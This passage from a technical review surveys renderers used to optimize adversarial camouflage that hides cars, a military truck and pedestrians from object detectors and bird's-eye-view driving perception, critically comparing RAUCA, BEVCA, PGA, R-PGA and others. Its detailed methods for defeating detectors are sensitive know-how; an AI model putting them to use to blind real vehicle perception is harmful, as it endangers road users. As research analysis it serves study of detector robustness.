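Training reduces only the difference between the network's images and CARLA's. Suppose a patch of real paint would have a brightness of 0.5 in a photograph, but CARLA makes it too glossy and renders it at 0.6. A perfectly trained network would also produce 0.6. A network that produced 0.55 would be closer to the photograph, but further training would push it toward 0.6. The test error of 7 grey levels therefore doesn't measure how closely the network's images match a real car.

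Some of the network's errors come from gaps in its training images. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, who developed RAUCA, object that earlier methods neglected varied weather. The formula could represent fog, which lowers the paint's contrast and adds grey light, by lowering M and raising B. But a network that has never trained on fog may output the wrong maps for it. More varied training images could fix this, but they could not add colour bleeding or blur, which the formula cannot represent.

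The background is another source of error. DTA and ACTIVE draw only the car and take the rest of the picture from the reference image. As with FCA, the car's shadow on the road still fits, but a reflection of the car in a puddle would show the reference colour. This mismatch probably has little effect on a detector.

Both networks also rely on a separate projection step to position the pattern, and they cannot correct errors in that step. *CNCA* (2024) uses a similar network but runs PyTorch3D's mesh rasterizer first, so a UV map determines the pattern's position before the network adds lighting.

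## Rasterizers corrected by a learned network

In a hybrid renderer, a mesh rasterizer places the texture on the car through a UV map. A network trained on simulator images then adds light, shadow and fog, so the rasterizer doesn't need a model of the sky. The network doesn't have to learn the car's shape or the position of the pattern, because the rasterizer supplies both.

### RAUCA's Environment Feature Extractor

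Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, joined the Neural Mesh Renderer to a network that they call the Environment Feature Extractor. For each scene, CARLA draws the car in white, and the program cuts the car out of the background. The extractor takes this cut-out and outputs two maps, M and B. The rasterizer draws the same car from the same camera position with the adversarial texture on it. The program then combines the raw render with the maps, pixel by pixel, and pastes the result onto the CARLA background:

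x = M · x_raw + B

This is ACTIVE's formula with a rasterized car in place of the projected square. The derivative of pixel p with respect to texel k is M_p · s_p · w_pk, where s_p · w_pk is the rasterizer's own derivative and M_p is one number from the network. M also has to correct for the rasterizer's built-in lighting. If that lighting gives a door a brightness factor of 0.8 and CARLA gives it 0.4, M should be 0.5 there.

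Fog changes both maps. Suppose a patch of the door has M = 0.6 and B = 0.05 in clear air, so raw values of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.59 and 0.11. Fog that lets 40% of the light through and has a brightness of 0.7 changes M to 0.24 and B to 0.44, so the same raw values become 0.66 and 0.46. The contrast falls from 0.48 to 0.19, whereas a plain rasterizer would draw the car at full contrast despite the fog.

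Zhou and colleagues train the extractor on plain cars in nine colours. The loss is the binary cross-entropy between the corrected render and CARLA's image, multiplied by h · w / s, the number of pixels in the image divided by the number that the car covers. A car that fills 2% of the image gets a weight of 50. Without the weight, distant cars would barely influence the training, because most of the image is empty. The weight lowered the mean error, measured on the car alone and apparently in grey levels out of 255, from 7.2 to 6.5 at 5 metres and from 6.8 to 5.2 at 20 metres. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether it also made the adversarial texture more effective.

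The two maps depend only on the white car, so running the network once is enough for all nine colours. In their extended paper, Zhou and colleagues do this and also draw the raw renders in advance, which cuts the time for an epoch (one pass through the training images) from 120 minutes to 9.

Pretraining the extractor on 120,960 images of three cars, a simple boat and a few basic shapes shortened the retraining for each new vehicle. Training levelled off after 5 epochs instead of 26 for an Audi A2, 10 instead of 51 for a Nissan Patrol, and 8 instead of 44 for a more detailed boat. Even for a plane, which resembles nothing in the pretraining set, it took 24 epochs instead of 132. Pretraining probably helps with unfamiliar objects because the rasterizer handles the shape, and light falls on a curved wing much as it falls on a cylinder. The test measures how soon the error stops changing, not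 how low it gets.

### Weather data and a change of material

The original RAUCA dataset combines four sun heights (−90, −30, 30 and 90 degrees relative to the horizon) with four fog densities (0, 25, 50 and 90 on CARLA's scale). For each of the 16 combinations, CARLA rendered the car at 20 locations from 128 camera positions, for a total of 40,960 images.

Zhou and colleagues optimized textures with and without the extractor, and with either one kind of weather or all 16. The table shows AP@0.5 on YOLOv3, the detector they attacked:

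| Images used for the texture | Rasterizer alone | Rasterizer and extractor |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60% | 42% |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64% | 30% |

The extractor helps in both rows, but the varied weather helps only when the extractor reproduces it. Without the extractor, the program pastes a clear, evenly lit car into fog and darkness. Zhou and colleagues think these unrealistic images mislead the optimization. The difference between 60% and 64% is small enough to be chance, but the rasterizer alone showed no gain from the extra weather.

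CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, so half of the original images were night scenes with nearly the same lighting. For the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues changed the sun heights to −90, 10, 45 and 90 degrees. They also randomized the camera positions and replaced the glossy car paint with a material that resembles the printed stickers they use on model cars. In Unreal Engine's settings, the sticker material has no metallic shine, a low specular value of 0.1 and a roughness of 0.4. The revised set has 32,768 images.

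Average AP over six detectors was 23.3% for a texture optimized in one kind of weather, 17.0% with the original 16 kinds, and 8.2% with the revised training set. The last drop of 8.8 points can't be attributed to the sticker material alone, because the sun heights and camera positions changed at the same time. The revised training set also matched the test better, since the test cars had the sticker material and the revised sun heights. Measuring the effect of the material would require two sets of images that differ only in material.

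Together, the two papers suggest that test conditions matter a great deal. Both tested the published ACTIVE square on the same car with the same six detectors. It averaged 48.7% in the original paper and 22.0% in the extended one, without being re-optimized. The figures for a car in normal paint were 78.5% and 75.1%. Less gloss would leave more of the pattern's contrast in the image, which could explain part of the drop, as could the new camera positions, but in either case scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

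The best available measurement of what a learned correction adds to a rasterizer comes from the extended paper, where the extractor lowered average AP from 20.1% to 9.1%.

### CNCA and TACO: networks that redraw the vehicle

*CNCA* and *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2025) pass the raw render through trained layers that output the final image of the vehicle, whereas the network in *RAUCA* never receives the texture.

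| | RAUCA | CNCA | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network receives | A white car | The raw render and the car as CARLA drew it | The raw render, a grey truck and a depth map |
| What it outputs | Two maps | The finished car | The finished truck |
| Textures in its training images | Nine plain colours | Plain colours | Patterns, paintings, noise and plain colours |
| Measured gain | AP falls from 20.1% to 9.1% | None reported | Image error falls from 0.031 to 0.025 with the grey truck |

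A network that redraws the vehicle could in principle reproduce the blur and colour bleeding that RAUCA's formula rules out. But CNCA trains its network, the Environment Feature Renderer, on images of cars in preset colours, which contain almost no examples of either effect. After training, it has to draw multicoloured patterns that differ a lot from those images. RAUCA's formula is safer here because it stays linear whatever the texture looks like. The gradient in CNCA also passes through all the trained layers, so it can be wrong even where the image looks right.

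CNCA's overall results don't show how well its renderer works, because the attack also uses a diffusion model to generate the texture from a text prompt such as "colorful camouflage". This makes the car look more natural but restricts the available patterns. Averaged over six detectors, AP was 49.5% for CNCA and 50.4% for ACTIVE. In the original RAUCA test, which used five of the same six detectors, RAUCA beat ACTIVE by about 8 points. CNCA's smaller lead may be due to its renderer, its diffusion model or both.

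TACO hides a military truck, the M923, from YOLOv8. Dimitriu and colleagues moved from CARLA's Unreal Engine 4 to Unreal Engine 5, partly for Lumen, which computes how light bounces between surfaces in real time. They placed the truck at 25 locations and rendered 2,000 images at each, using a library of 4,000 textures. Half are random noise, and the rest are photographed patterns, Van Gogh paintings and plain colours. Unlike DTA, TACO can train on patterned vehicles, because the rasterizer and the engine use the same UV map.

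Dimitriu and colleagues present the grey truck as a key innovation, but ACTIVE already used a grey reference. RAUCA's extractor receives the car itself, painted white, although they say that RAUCA takes its lighting from the background. Without the grey truck, TACO's network gets only the raw render and the depth map, neither of which contains the scene's shadows. The ablation therefore shows that the network needs some picture of the lit vehicle, not that TACO's picture is better than RAUCA's. The gain from adding the grey truck looks modest, perhaps because the network can learn typical shading from the truck's shape without it, and misses mainly the shadows that other objects cast on the truck.

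TACO reduced YOLOv8's AP from 73.0% to 1.0%, compared with 28.7% for a DTA square that Dimitriu and colleagues re-optimized for the truck. However, they appear to have rendered the test images with their own network instead of Unreal Engine, so the 1.0% doesn't account for any error in the renderer. They did not optimize the texture at the test locations, but they had trained the network on all 25. The dataset has no night scenes or varied weather, and they did no physical test.

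### BEVCA: one car seen by six cameras

Many self-driving systems merge the images from several cameras into one bird's-eye-view (BEV) map instead of running a separate detector on each image. The map is a grid of the ground around the car, and each cell holds a list of numbers called features. Other parts of the system use the map to locate vehicles in 3D or to mark which cells they occupy, so a texture that changes the map could affect both tasks.

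*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, by the group behind RAUCA and CNCA, introduces BEVCA, an attack on these perception systems. The attack needs a renderer that draws the painted car correctly for six cameras mounted on another vehicle.

PyTorch3D, the rasterizer in BEVCA, needs each camera's pose relative to the painted car. Earlier attacks got this directly, because they placed the camera around the car themselves. CARLA gives the six camera poses relative to the self-driving car, so BEVCA converts them through the world's coordinates:

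pose for the rasterizer = (world → painted car) · (self-driving car → world) · (camera pose on the self-driving car)

Suppose the self-driving car is at (30, 20) metres on a map and faces east, and the painted car is at (50, 20) and faces north. A camera 2 metres ahead of the self-driving car's centre is at (32, 20), 18 metres west of the painted car. West is to the left of a car facing north, so the rasterizer draws the painted car's left side from 18 metres away. The program also flips one axis because CARLA and PyTorch3D use mirror-image coordinate systems.

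All six views use the same texture, so where two neighbouring cameras both show the car, their gradients for the same texel add up. CNCA's pretrained network adds the light and weather to each view. It was trained on images centred on the car, while a car-mounted camera may show the car small, off-centre or cut off at the edge. The BEVCA paper has no ablation of the renderer, so it doesn't show whether this mismatch weakens the attack.

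The loss is the average difference between two BEV maps, one from images with the painted car and the other from the same scenes with the car removed. The optimization minimizes this difference so that the map looks as if the road were empty. The loss counts only cells whose distance and direction from the self-driving car are within 15 metres and 15 degrees of the painted car's true position. For a painted car 20 metres away, this region is a wedge from 5 to 35 metres, or about 3% of a map that extends 51.2 metres in each direction.

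The choice of loss had a large effect on BEVFormer-base, the model that supplied the gradients:

| What the optimization targets | AP |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal paint) | 61.8% |
| Detection scores | 56.4% |
| Features inside the detection stage | 47.1% |
| Features of the separate camera images | 39.2% |
| The whole BEV map | 61.2% |
| The BEV map near the car | 19.1% |

The published CNCA texture, which targets an ordinary 2D detector, left AP at 56.7%. An attack on BEVFormer's own detection scores did no better, even with a renderer made for six cameras. BEVCA's advantage in simulation therefore comes mainly from its loss function.

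The optimization used 2,500 samples of six images each and took about 20 hours on one NVIDIA A800 graphics card. The target models had been trained on nuScenes, a dataset of real street scenes, and did badly on CARLA's images, so they were fine-tuned before the attack. BEVFormer-base's AP for a normally painted car rose from 30.9% to 61.8%, the starting point in the table, after one epoch of fine-tuning on 500 CARLA samples. BEVCA also lowered the AP of the original model, before fine-tuning, from 30.9% to 8.0%.

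For the physical test, the group printed the UV map, stuck it to a full-size Audi, and built a platform with six cameras in the nuScenes arrangement. They recorded 150 samples each for normal paint, the CNCA texture and the BEVCA texture. The success rate is the share of the cars detected in normal paint that the model missed in the adversarial one:

| Model | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
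| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

BEVCA averaged 51.18% over the three black-box models. Most physical tests in the field use toy cars, so this is unusually good evidence. But CNCA, which wasn't made for these models, averaged 35.8%, so BEVCA's specialized optimization added about 15 points. Some of the remaining 36 points may come from covering a car in any strange print, since the test had no random pattern as a control. With 150 samples, chance could also shift each rate by several points. The paper doesn't state whether the models in this test had been fine-tuned on CARLA.

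Fine-tuning on BEVCA images can also make a model more robust to the attack. With 500 samples of the camouflaged car, BEVFormer-base's AP under attack rose from 19.1% to 61.5%, and BEVFormer-small's rose from 28.5% to 47.9%. This shows that the models can learn to recognize one texture. An attacker could still optimize a new texture against the fine-tuned model, but the experiment didn't test this.

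### Where hybrids still go wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested RAUCA's final texture in 16 kinds of CARLA weather not used in training, including rain and a dust storm. Average AP was 8.4%, almost the same as the 8.2% in the weather used in training. But AP for ACTIVE's square, which was not trained in such varied weather, also barely changed, from 22.0% to 23.0%. This test provides little evidence about the extractor, because CARLA rendered the test images without it.

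RAUCA did less well in real fog. Zhou and colleagues photographed model cars in fog from a smoke machine, and YOLOv3's AP, which is lower when the camouflage works better, was 20.0% for RAUCA, 16.3% for ACTIVE and 15.8% for DTA. RAUCA was the only one of the three optimized with simulated fog. They say they couldn't keep the fog equally dense, so the order may be an accident, but the test provides no evidence that the simulated fog helped.

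Changing the viewpoint seems to weaken RAUCA's texture more than changing the weather does. *ALLUDE* put the texture on an Audi e-tron in Unreal Engine 5.7 and tested it on DETR, a detector that RAUCA had not attacked. From one fixed, raised camera, AP was 0% in all nine kinds of weather. In clear weather at noon, AP averaged 46% over the other four camera paths, three of which moved around or over the car. The fixed-camera result is less impressive than it looks, because a random pattern also reduced AP to 10% or less in five of the nine conditions.

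Reflections of nearby objects are harder to judge, because the RAUCA, CNCA and TACO experiments don't measure them separately. A red van's reflection in the lacquer belongs in B, since it lies on top of the paint, but RAUCA's white reference car can hide it. Suppose M is 0.9 and the reflection adds 0.3 to the red channel. The white car should show 1.2, but image values stop at 1.0. A patch with M = 1.0 and no reflection would also show 1.0. On a mid-grey car, the two patches would show 0.75 and 0.5, so a grey reference gives the network more information. The sticker material avoids much of this problem by reflecting less, but this only helps attackers who use a similar material.

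Like DTA's network, all of these networks reproduce their simulator's errors. Lou and colleagues argue that relying on CARLA steers the optimization towards features of its simplified images. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives some support for this, describing patches on the road in CARLA whose colours bleached in daylight. The researchers considered modelling the effect but instead switched off the lighting on the patches. A hybrid renderer trained in CARLA would learn the bleaching, and the optimization would then adapt the texture to survive it, whether or not the same thing happens with a real camera in sunlight.

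RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE also shrinks outside the simulator. In CARLA, it was about 14 points in the extended paper's test and 10 in Lou and colleagues' comparison. It was only 5 points on 1:12 model cars, where Zhou and colleagues measured an average AP of 44.8% for RAUCA and 49.7% for ACTIVE.

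## Renderers reconstructed from photographs

A renderer trained on CARLA images learns CARLA's rendering errors. One alternative is to photograph the real car from many sides and fit a 3D scene to the photographs, which also removes the need for a ready-made mesh. The fitted scene can reproduce the car almost perfectly in its original paint, but an attack depends on how the car would look in different paint, and the photographs contain much less information about that.

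### Adding up colour along a ray

The program first estimates where the camera was for each photograph. Structure from motion does this by matching distinctive points between photographs, and it also produces rough 3D positions for those points. The program then renders the scene from each camera position, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the scene by gradient descent. This fitting requires a differentiable renderer, which an attacker can reuse by replacing the photograph-matching loss with a detector's loss.

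A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To colour a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along the ray, and adds up their colours:

C = Σ_i t_i α_i c_i

α_i = 1 − exp(−σ_i δ_i)

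t_i = (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) … (1 − α_{i−1})

Here c_i is the colour at point i, σ_i is the density there, and δ_i is the distance to the next point. The opacity α_i is the share of light that point i blocks, and t_i is the share of light from point i that gets past the points in front of it.

Suppose a ray meets three points with opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 and brightnesses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The first contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Only 40% of the light from behind gets past it, so the second contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08. The second lets through half of that 40%, so the third contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. The pixel's brightness is the sum of these, 0.652, plus 4% of the light from whatever lies further back.

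### Ellipsoids instead of a network

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the network with soft ellipsoids, called Gaussians, using between one and five million in each of its scenes. Each Gaussian has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The fitting starts from the points found by structure from motion, then adjusts the Gaussians, adds new ones and sometimes removes old ones.

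To draw an image, the program projects each ellipsoid onto it as a soft ellipse (a "splat"), sorts the ellipses by depth, and blends them from front to back. The blending formula is the same as for a radiance field, but the opacity now comes from the ellipse:

α_i = o_i · exp(−½ dᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ d)

where o_i is the Gaussian's own opacity, d is the pixel's offset from the centre of the ellipse, and the matrix Σ_i describes the shape of the ellipse. A Gaussian with an opacity of 0.9 has α = 0.9 at its centre, 0.55 one standard deviation away and 0.12 two standard deviations away.

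If the shapes and opacities stay fixed, the image is linear in the colours, as with a mesh rasterizer. The derivative of a pixel with respect to the colour of Gaussian i is t_i α_i. For the three opacities in the ray example, the derivatives are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.16.

Splatting is much faster than rendering a radiance field because it needs no network and skips empty space. At 100 points per ray, a radiance field would need about 207 million network queries for one 1920 by 1080 image. Kerbl and colleagues rendered images of that size at 30 frames per second or more, while the fastest radiance fields reached 10 to 15. Their method took 51 minutes to fit a scene and gave slightly better quality than Mip-NeRF360, the best radiance field at the time, which took up to 48 hours.

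Rendering speed matters because an attack requires so many images. R-PGA's optimization uses eight images in each of 20,000 steps, or 160,000 in total. Rendering them would take about an hour and a half at 30 frames per second, not counting gradient computation, but more than 18 days at ten seconds per image.

### Attacks based on radiance fields

*Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) optimizes the texture of a radiance-field car so that 3D detectors miss both the car and the other objects in the scene. The car came from Lift3D, a generator trained on images generated by another network, not from photographs of a real car. Separate vectors control the car's shape and texture, and only the texture vector was changed. At each step, the method rendered the car at a random position on the ground, pasted it into a street photograph from nuScenes, and updated the texture to lower the detector's confidence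 in all its detections.

For the detector BEVDet, average precision over all object classes fell from 30.7% to 13.2%. But pasting in the same car with its ordinary texture lowered the score to 23.4%, so about 7 of the 17.5 points lost were not due to the adversarial pattern. The pasted car lowers the score with either texture because it hides objects behind it and because a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lighting on the car does not match the street photographs, which could make the texture less effective on a real car.

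*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a radiance field mainly to store the pattern. Its attack, TT3D, aims to make an image classifier give an object a specific wrong label. TT3D fits a radiance field to images of the object and converts the field to a mesh, which nvdiffrast renders. A feature grid and a small network compute the colour of each vertex. TT3D optimizes the grid and the network instead of the colours themselves, and also moves the vertices slightly.

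When Huang and colleagues optimized the colours and vertices directly against the classifier ResNet-101, the attack succeeded in 99.9% of images on that network but in no more than 8.7% on any of ten others. TT3D succeeded in 89.0% on ResNet-101 and in 51.5% to 89.1% on the others. Neighbouring vertices share features in the grid, so the optimizer probably can't give each one an unrelated colour, which is similar to the effect of a smoothness penalty. The direct version had no limit on its colour changes, which may exaggerate TT3D's advantage.

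Their most useful test for comparing renderers kept the objects the same and changed only the program that drew them:

| Classifier | nvdiffrast | Blender | MeshLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (supplied the gradients) | 89.0% | 83.9% | 60.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.1% | 60.2% | 51.2% |

Huang and colleagues report no significant loss between renderers, but the success rate on DenseNet-121 dropped by 38 points in MeshLab. Different lighting and shading can therefore make an attack much less effective, even when the shape and colours are exactly right.

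The attack worked better on 3D-printed objects than in MeshLab. Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects and filmed each from all sides against three backgrounds. The classifiers assigned the intended label to between 76% and 92% of frames, depending on the background and the classifier. They tested each object only on the classifier whose gradients they had used to create it.

### PGA and Gaussians that hide one another

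*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGA, the first texture attack to use Gaussian splatting. PGA needs 200 to 300 images of the target, which can be frames from one video. It reconstructs the whole scene, uses a segmentation network to find the car in each rendered view, and changes only the colours of the Gaussians on the car. It also adds faint noise to the background to make detection easier, so that the pattern must be more effective to fool the detector.

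An ordinary Gaussian reconstruction has no proper surface. Some Gaussians float just inside the bodywork, where others hide them from most directions. This does no harm when fitting the reconstruction to photographs, as long as the blended colours are right. In an attack, however, the hidden Gaussians act as a second layer of colour beneath the visible one.

The outer Gaussians on a car door might block 90% of the light from a Gaussian behind them when the camera faces the door, but only 30% when it points along the side of the car. The inner Gaussian then has seven times as much influence on the second view as on the first. The optimizer can colour the inner Gaussian to fool the detector in the second view and the outer ones to fool it in the first, which a real door can't reproduce because only one layer of its paint is visible.

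PGA reduces this problem by adding loss terms during reconstruction that pull the Gaussians onto the object's surface. These terms come from an earlier method, SuGaR. After the attack, PGA also uses SuGaR's mesh extraction to turn the coloured Gaussians into a texture for printing.

To compare PGA with older attacks, Lou and colleagues reconstructed a car from CARLA images and tested the finished textures in CARLA. Most of the textures covered only part of the body. Averaged over four detectors, AP@0.5 was 22.9% for PGA and 44.3% for RAUCA. The supplement to the PGA paper reports averages of 5.9% and 11.0% with the whole body covered, which shrinks PGA's lead from 21 points to 5. Part of the larger lead may come from limiting RAUCA to a small area, since its original design covers the whole car.

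PGA also produced one of the few results in which both the reconstruction and the test used photographs of a full-size car. Lou and colleagues filmed a Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan from a drone, reconstructed it from 282 frames, and applied the pattern as stickers. AP on Faster R-CNN, the detector that supplied the gradients, fell from 88.5% to 25.7%. In the CARLA test with partial coverage, the same detector's AP was 3.6%. The cars and scenes differ, so the 22-point gap does not measure renderer error, but the attack was less effective in the real test even though the actual car had been reconstructed. Lou and colleagues also did not test a car with random stickers for comparison.

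The same procedure works for objects other than cars. For a pedestrian in CARLA, PGA lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 100% to 12.7%, but YOLOv5, whose gradients were not used in the attack, still scored 81.0%. Lou and colleagues also reconstructed a car from infrared images, since Gaussians can store whatever brightness a camera records.

### A different pattern for every camera

A more basic fault is how splatting stores colour. The reflection of a street lamp slides along a car's bonnet as the camera moves, so a Gaussian on the bonnet has to look bright from one direction and dark from another. Ordinary splatting represents this variation in colour with spherical harmonics, the same smooth patterns on a sphere that can describe incoming light. A typical scene uses nine numbers per colour channel for each Gaussian, whereas matt paint needs only one.

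An optimizer can use the extra numbers to show each camera a different pattern. Suppose the detector is easiest to fool when a patch of the door looks bright from the front of the car and dark from the rear. A Gaussian could have the brightness

0.5 + 0.4u

where u is 1 when the camera is straight ahead of the car and −1 when it is straight behind. A camera 45 degrees ahead of the door would see 0.78, and one 45 degrees behind would see 0.22. The detector's loss falls in both views. But a printer can give the patch only one colour, and a compromise of 0.5 matches neither view.

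Averaging over many cameras does not fix this. EOT is meant to produce one texture that works from every side, but the Gaussians can show a different texture to each camera. The loss is then better than any printed pattern could achieve. Hull, Yang and colleagues exploit the same property in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) and *ComplicitSplat* (2025) to attack splat scenes themselves, for example by making a digital car look normal from the ground and like a road from above.

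Adv3D and TT3D avoid the fault by making colour independent of viewing direction. PGA keeps the spherical harmonics but optimizes only the first number in each channel, which changes the colour equally from every direction. In the example, the optimizer could change the 0.5 but not the 0.4u. The PGA supplement shows textures made without this restriction or the surface terms, whose patterns visibly change between viewpoints.

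Even with this restriction, PGA optimizes the light that leaves the car rather than the colour of its paint. Suppose a door is in shade with a brightness factor of 0.3, and the optimizer sets two neighbouring Gaussians to 0.6 and 0.2. No matt paint could look as bright as 0.6 there, because even pure white would show only 0.3. If the printer uses the optimized values as paint colours, a camera will record 0.18 and 0.06, so the contrast falls from 0.4 to 0.12.

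The gradient has the same error because, for ordinary splatting, it is t_i α_i, with no brightness factor. A Gaussian in deep shade therefore seems to influence the detector as much as one in full sun. A more accurate reconstruction of the original car would not correct this, because every photograph shows the paint and the light multiplied together.

### Separating the paint from the light

R-PGA replaces the view-dependent colour with a description of the material. In this March 2026 follow-up to PGA, Lou and colleagues give each Gaussian four properties:

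- The albedo is the colour of the paint itself.
- The metallic value ranges from 0 for materials such as ordinary paint, whose reflections keep the colour of the light, to 1 for bare metal, which tints them.
- The roughness sets how sharp or blurred the reflections are.
- The surface normal comes from the ellipsoid's shortest axis, since a Gaussian on a surface tends to be flat like a coin.

The program computes each Gaussian's colour from these properties using the rendering equation and a standard Disney BRDF. An environment map supplies the direct light. Spherical harmonics still describe the light that bounces off other surfaces, and a visibility term accounts for parts of the car that block light.

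R-PGA first fits all of these values to images of the car. During the attack, it optimizes only the albedo and keeps the shape and the other material properties fixed, so each patch has the same paint from every camera position. Its reflections can still move, but the optimizer can't design them separately for each view. Replacing the environment map changes the light on the car, so the program can test the same paint at noon and at dusk without new photographs.

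As in DTA, paint color is hard to separate from lighting because a dark pixel could be dark paint in the sun or pale paint in the shade. Photographs from many sides help identify reflections, which shift as the camera moves, but they don't determine how bright the light was. The attack replaces the original albedo, so errors in it matter less than errors in the roughness or metallic values, which stay the same under the new pattern.

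R-PGA's use of stickers may help with this. Before taking the images, the attacker marks the area for the pattern with plain stickers so that a segmentation network can find it. The reconstruction therefore estimates the gloss of the stickers rather than the lacquer underneath. If the final pattern is on the same kind of film, those estimates should apply to it too.

The environment map still can't reproduce partial shadows from nearby objects. It treats all light as coming from far away, so a tree in the map dims the sun for the whole car instead of shading only the bonnet.

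### Relighting the background

When R-PGA relights a car, it must also change the background, because a car lit for dusk would look wrong in a street photographed at noon. Lou and colleagues tried to estimate materials for the whole scene, but the reconstruction failed because too few images showed the outer parts of the street. R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car and repaints the background with an image-translation model, a network that turns one picture into another. The model takes the original image, the relit car and the new environment map, and produces the same street in matching light.

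In R-PGA's published formula, the renderer draws only the area that carries the pattern, and the rest of the car comes from the original image. The windows and tyres of a car photographed at noon would therefore keep their noon lighting in a dusk scene. This error is probably small when the pattern covers most of the body, but with partial coverage it could leave a visible jump in brightness at the edge of the pattern.

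After optimization, the program extracts a texture from the Gaussians with SuGaR's method, as PGA does. This step happens too late for gradient descent to correct its errors, as does the conversion from face colours to a UV map in DAS and FCA. The CARLA tests include the extraction errors because the simulator renders the extracted texture.

Lou and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure its contribution. The table gives AP@0.5 in CARLA. The last part is a sampling method that favours difficult views and lighting.

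| Version | YOLOv3 (supplied the gradients) | Five other detectors | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-PGA | 2.3% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Without relightable reconstruction | 8.2% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Without the relit background | 6.8% | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Without sampling of difficult conditions | 6.5% | 10.3% | 9.7% |

Relightable reconstruction makes the largest difference, about 6 points. Without it, the optimizer loses both the separate albedo and the ability to vary the light on the car. A version with separate albedo and fixed light would show how much of the gain comes from correcting the view-dependent colour. Even without relightable reconstruction, the attack lowers AP to 12.6%, from more than 60% for the car in normal paint. The fault in ordinary splatting therefore seems to weaken an attack in CARLA but leave it strong.

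All of these results still depend on the simulator. Lou and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for relying on CARLA, but to make the comparison fair they reconstructed the car from CARLA images and tested the textures in CARLA. The reconstruction therefore copied CARLA's gloss and shadow, which was an advantage in the test. This ablation could not show any benefit from modelling real light more faithfully.

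The background model depends on CARLA too. Its training set contains 21,600 pairs of CARLA images showing 18 kinds of vehicle in five kinds of weather and light. An attacker could reconstruct a real car from a short video, but training the background model without a simulator would require pairs of photographs taken from exactly the same position in different weather, with everything else in the street unmoved.

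## Rendering clothes on moving bodies

A car keeps its shape, so the camera's position alone determines which texels appear at which pixels. For clothing, this also depends on the wearer's pose and how the cloth hangs at that moment.

Suppose a shirt has alternating dark and light squares, each 5 centimetres wide. If a fold hides one light square, the dark squares on either side meet, and the camera records a dark block 10 centimetres wide. A renderer with one rigid mesh never draws that block, so the optimizer can't account for its effect on the detector. A rigid mesh also can't reproduce arms swinging in front of the chest or the shirt sliding over the body. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) describes a related "segment-missing problem", in which the camera sees only part of a heavily deformed patch.

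### Patterns painted on the body

*Learning Transferable 3D Adversarial Cloaks for Deep Trained Detectors* (Maesumi, Zhu et al., 2021) models different poses but not loose cloth. It uses SMPL, a parametric body model learned from thousands of 3D scans, in which ten numbers set the body's shape and 72 set its pose. Every SMPL mesh has the same triangles in the same order, so a colour assigned to a triangle on the chest stays there in any pose.

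Maesumi and colleagues divided the body mesh more finely to fit in more detail, then gave each face one colour. They used PyTorch3D to render 12 bodies in various poses under a single point light, and pasted the renders onto photographs. With the camera within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a pattern on the chest and thighs hid the body from YOLOv2 in 93% of images and from Faster R-CNN in 91%. Without the pattern, the detectors missed the body in 1% of images. The success rate fell towards zero at wider angles, where the pattern turns out of view. They tested only static poses and did not print the pattern. The pattern also lies directly on the body mesh, so it can't crease or slide as a shirt does.

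*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) treats a person much like a car, using the Neural Mesh Renderer to draw a person mesh with 1,840 faces, apparently in a single pose. The optimization first matches the colours to a snowy, forest or desert background to fool human eyes, then adjusts them to fool YOLOv3.

Gradient descent sets the colours in both stages. If the attack may adjust only some of the faces in the second stage, differential evolution, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions, chooses which ones. With 800 faces, the attack succeeded in 67.2% of images in one scene, compared with 59.4% for randomly chosen faces. This improvement takes a lot of computation, because the search tests about 200 candidates and each one requires a complete texture optimization.

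With all the faces available, the attack lowered the share of images in which YOLOv3 detected the person from 100% to 25.4% in snow, 23.8% in the forest and 10.0% in the desert. The first stage alone lowered it to 72.6%, 68.8% and 29.8%, so in the desert most of the effect came from ordinary camouflage. Sun and colleagues tested only rendered images.

### A camouflage pattern made of a few colours

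*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses separate meshes for the person, a T-shirt and trousers. The garment meshes come from Clo3D, a clothing design program that builds garments from flat pieces of cloth. The UV map is therefore also a sewing pattern, which can be printed on fabric, cut out and sewn.

The texture imitates digital camouflage, in which every pixel has one of a few fixed colours. This is awkward for gradient descent, since a pixel can't change gradually from green to brown. Hu and colleagues solve the problem with a generator that works in four steps:

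1. It scatters control points over the texture and assigns each one a colour.
2. At each pixel, it gives every control point a weight that shrinks with distance. A colour's share of the total weight is its probability, p.
3. It adds a random number g to the logarithm of each probability and picks the colour with the highest result. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this picks each colour with exactly the right probability.
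4. During optimization, it replaces this abrupt choice with a smooth blend.

The blend is

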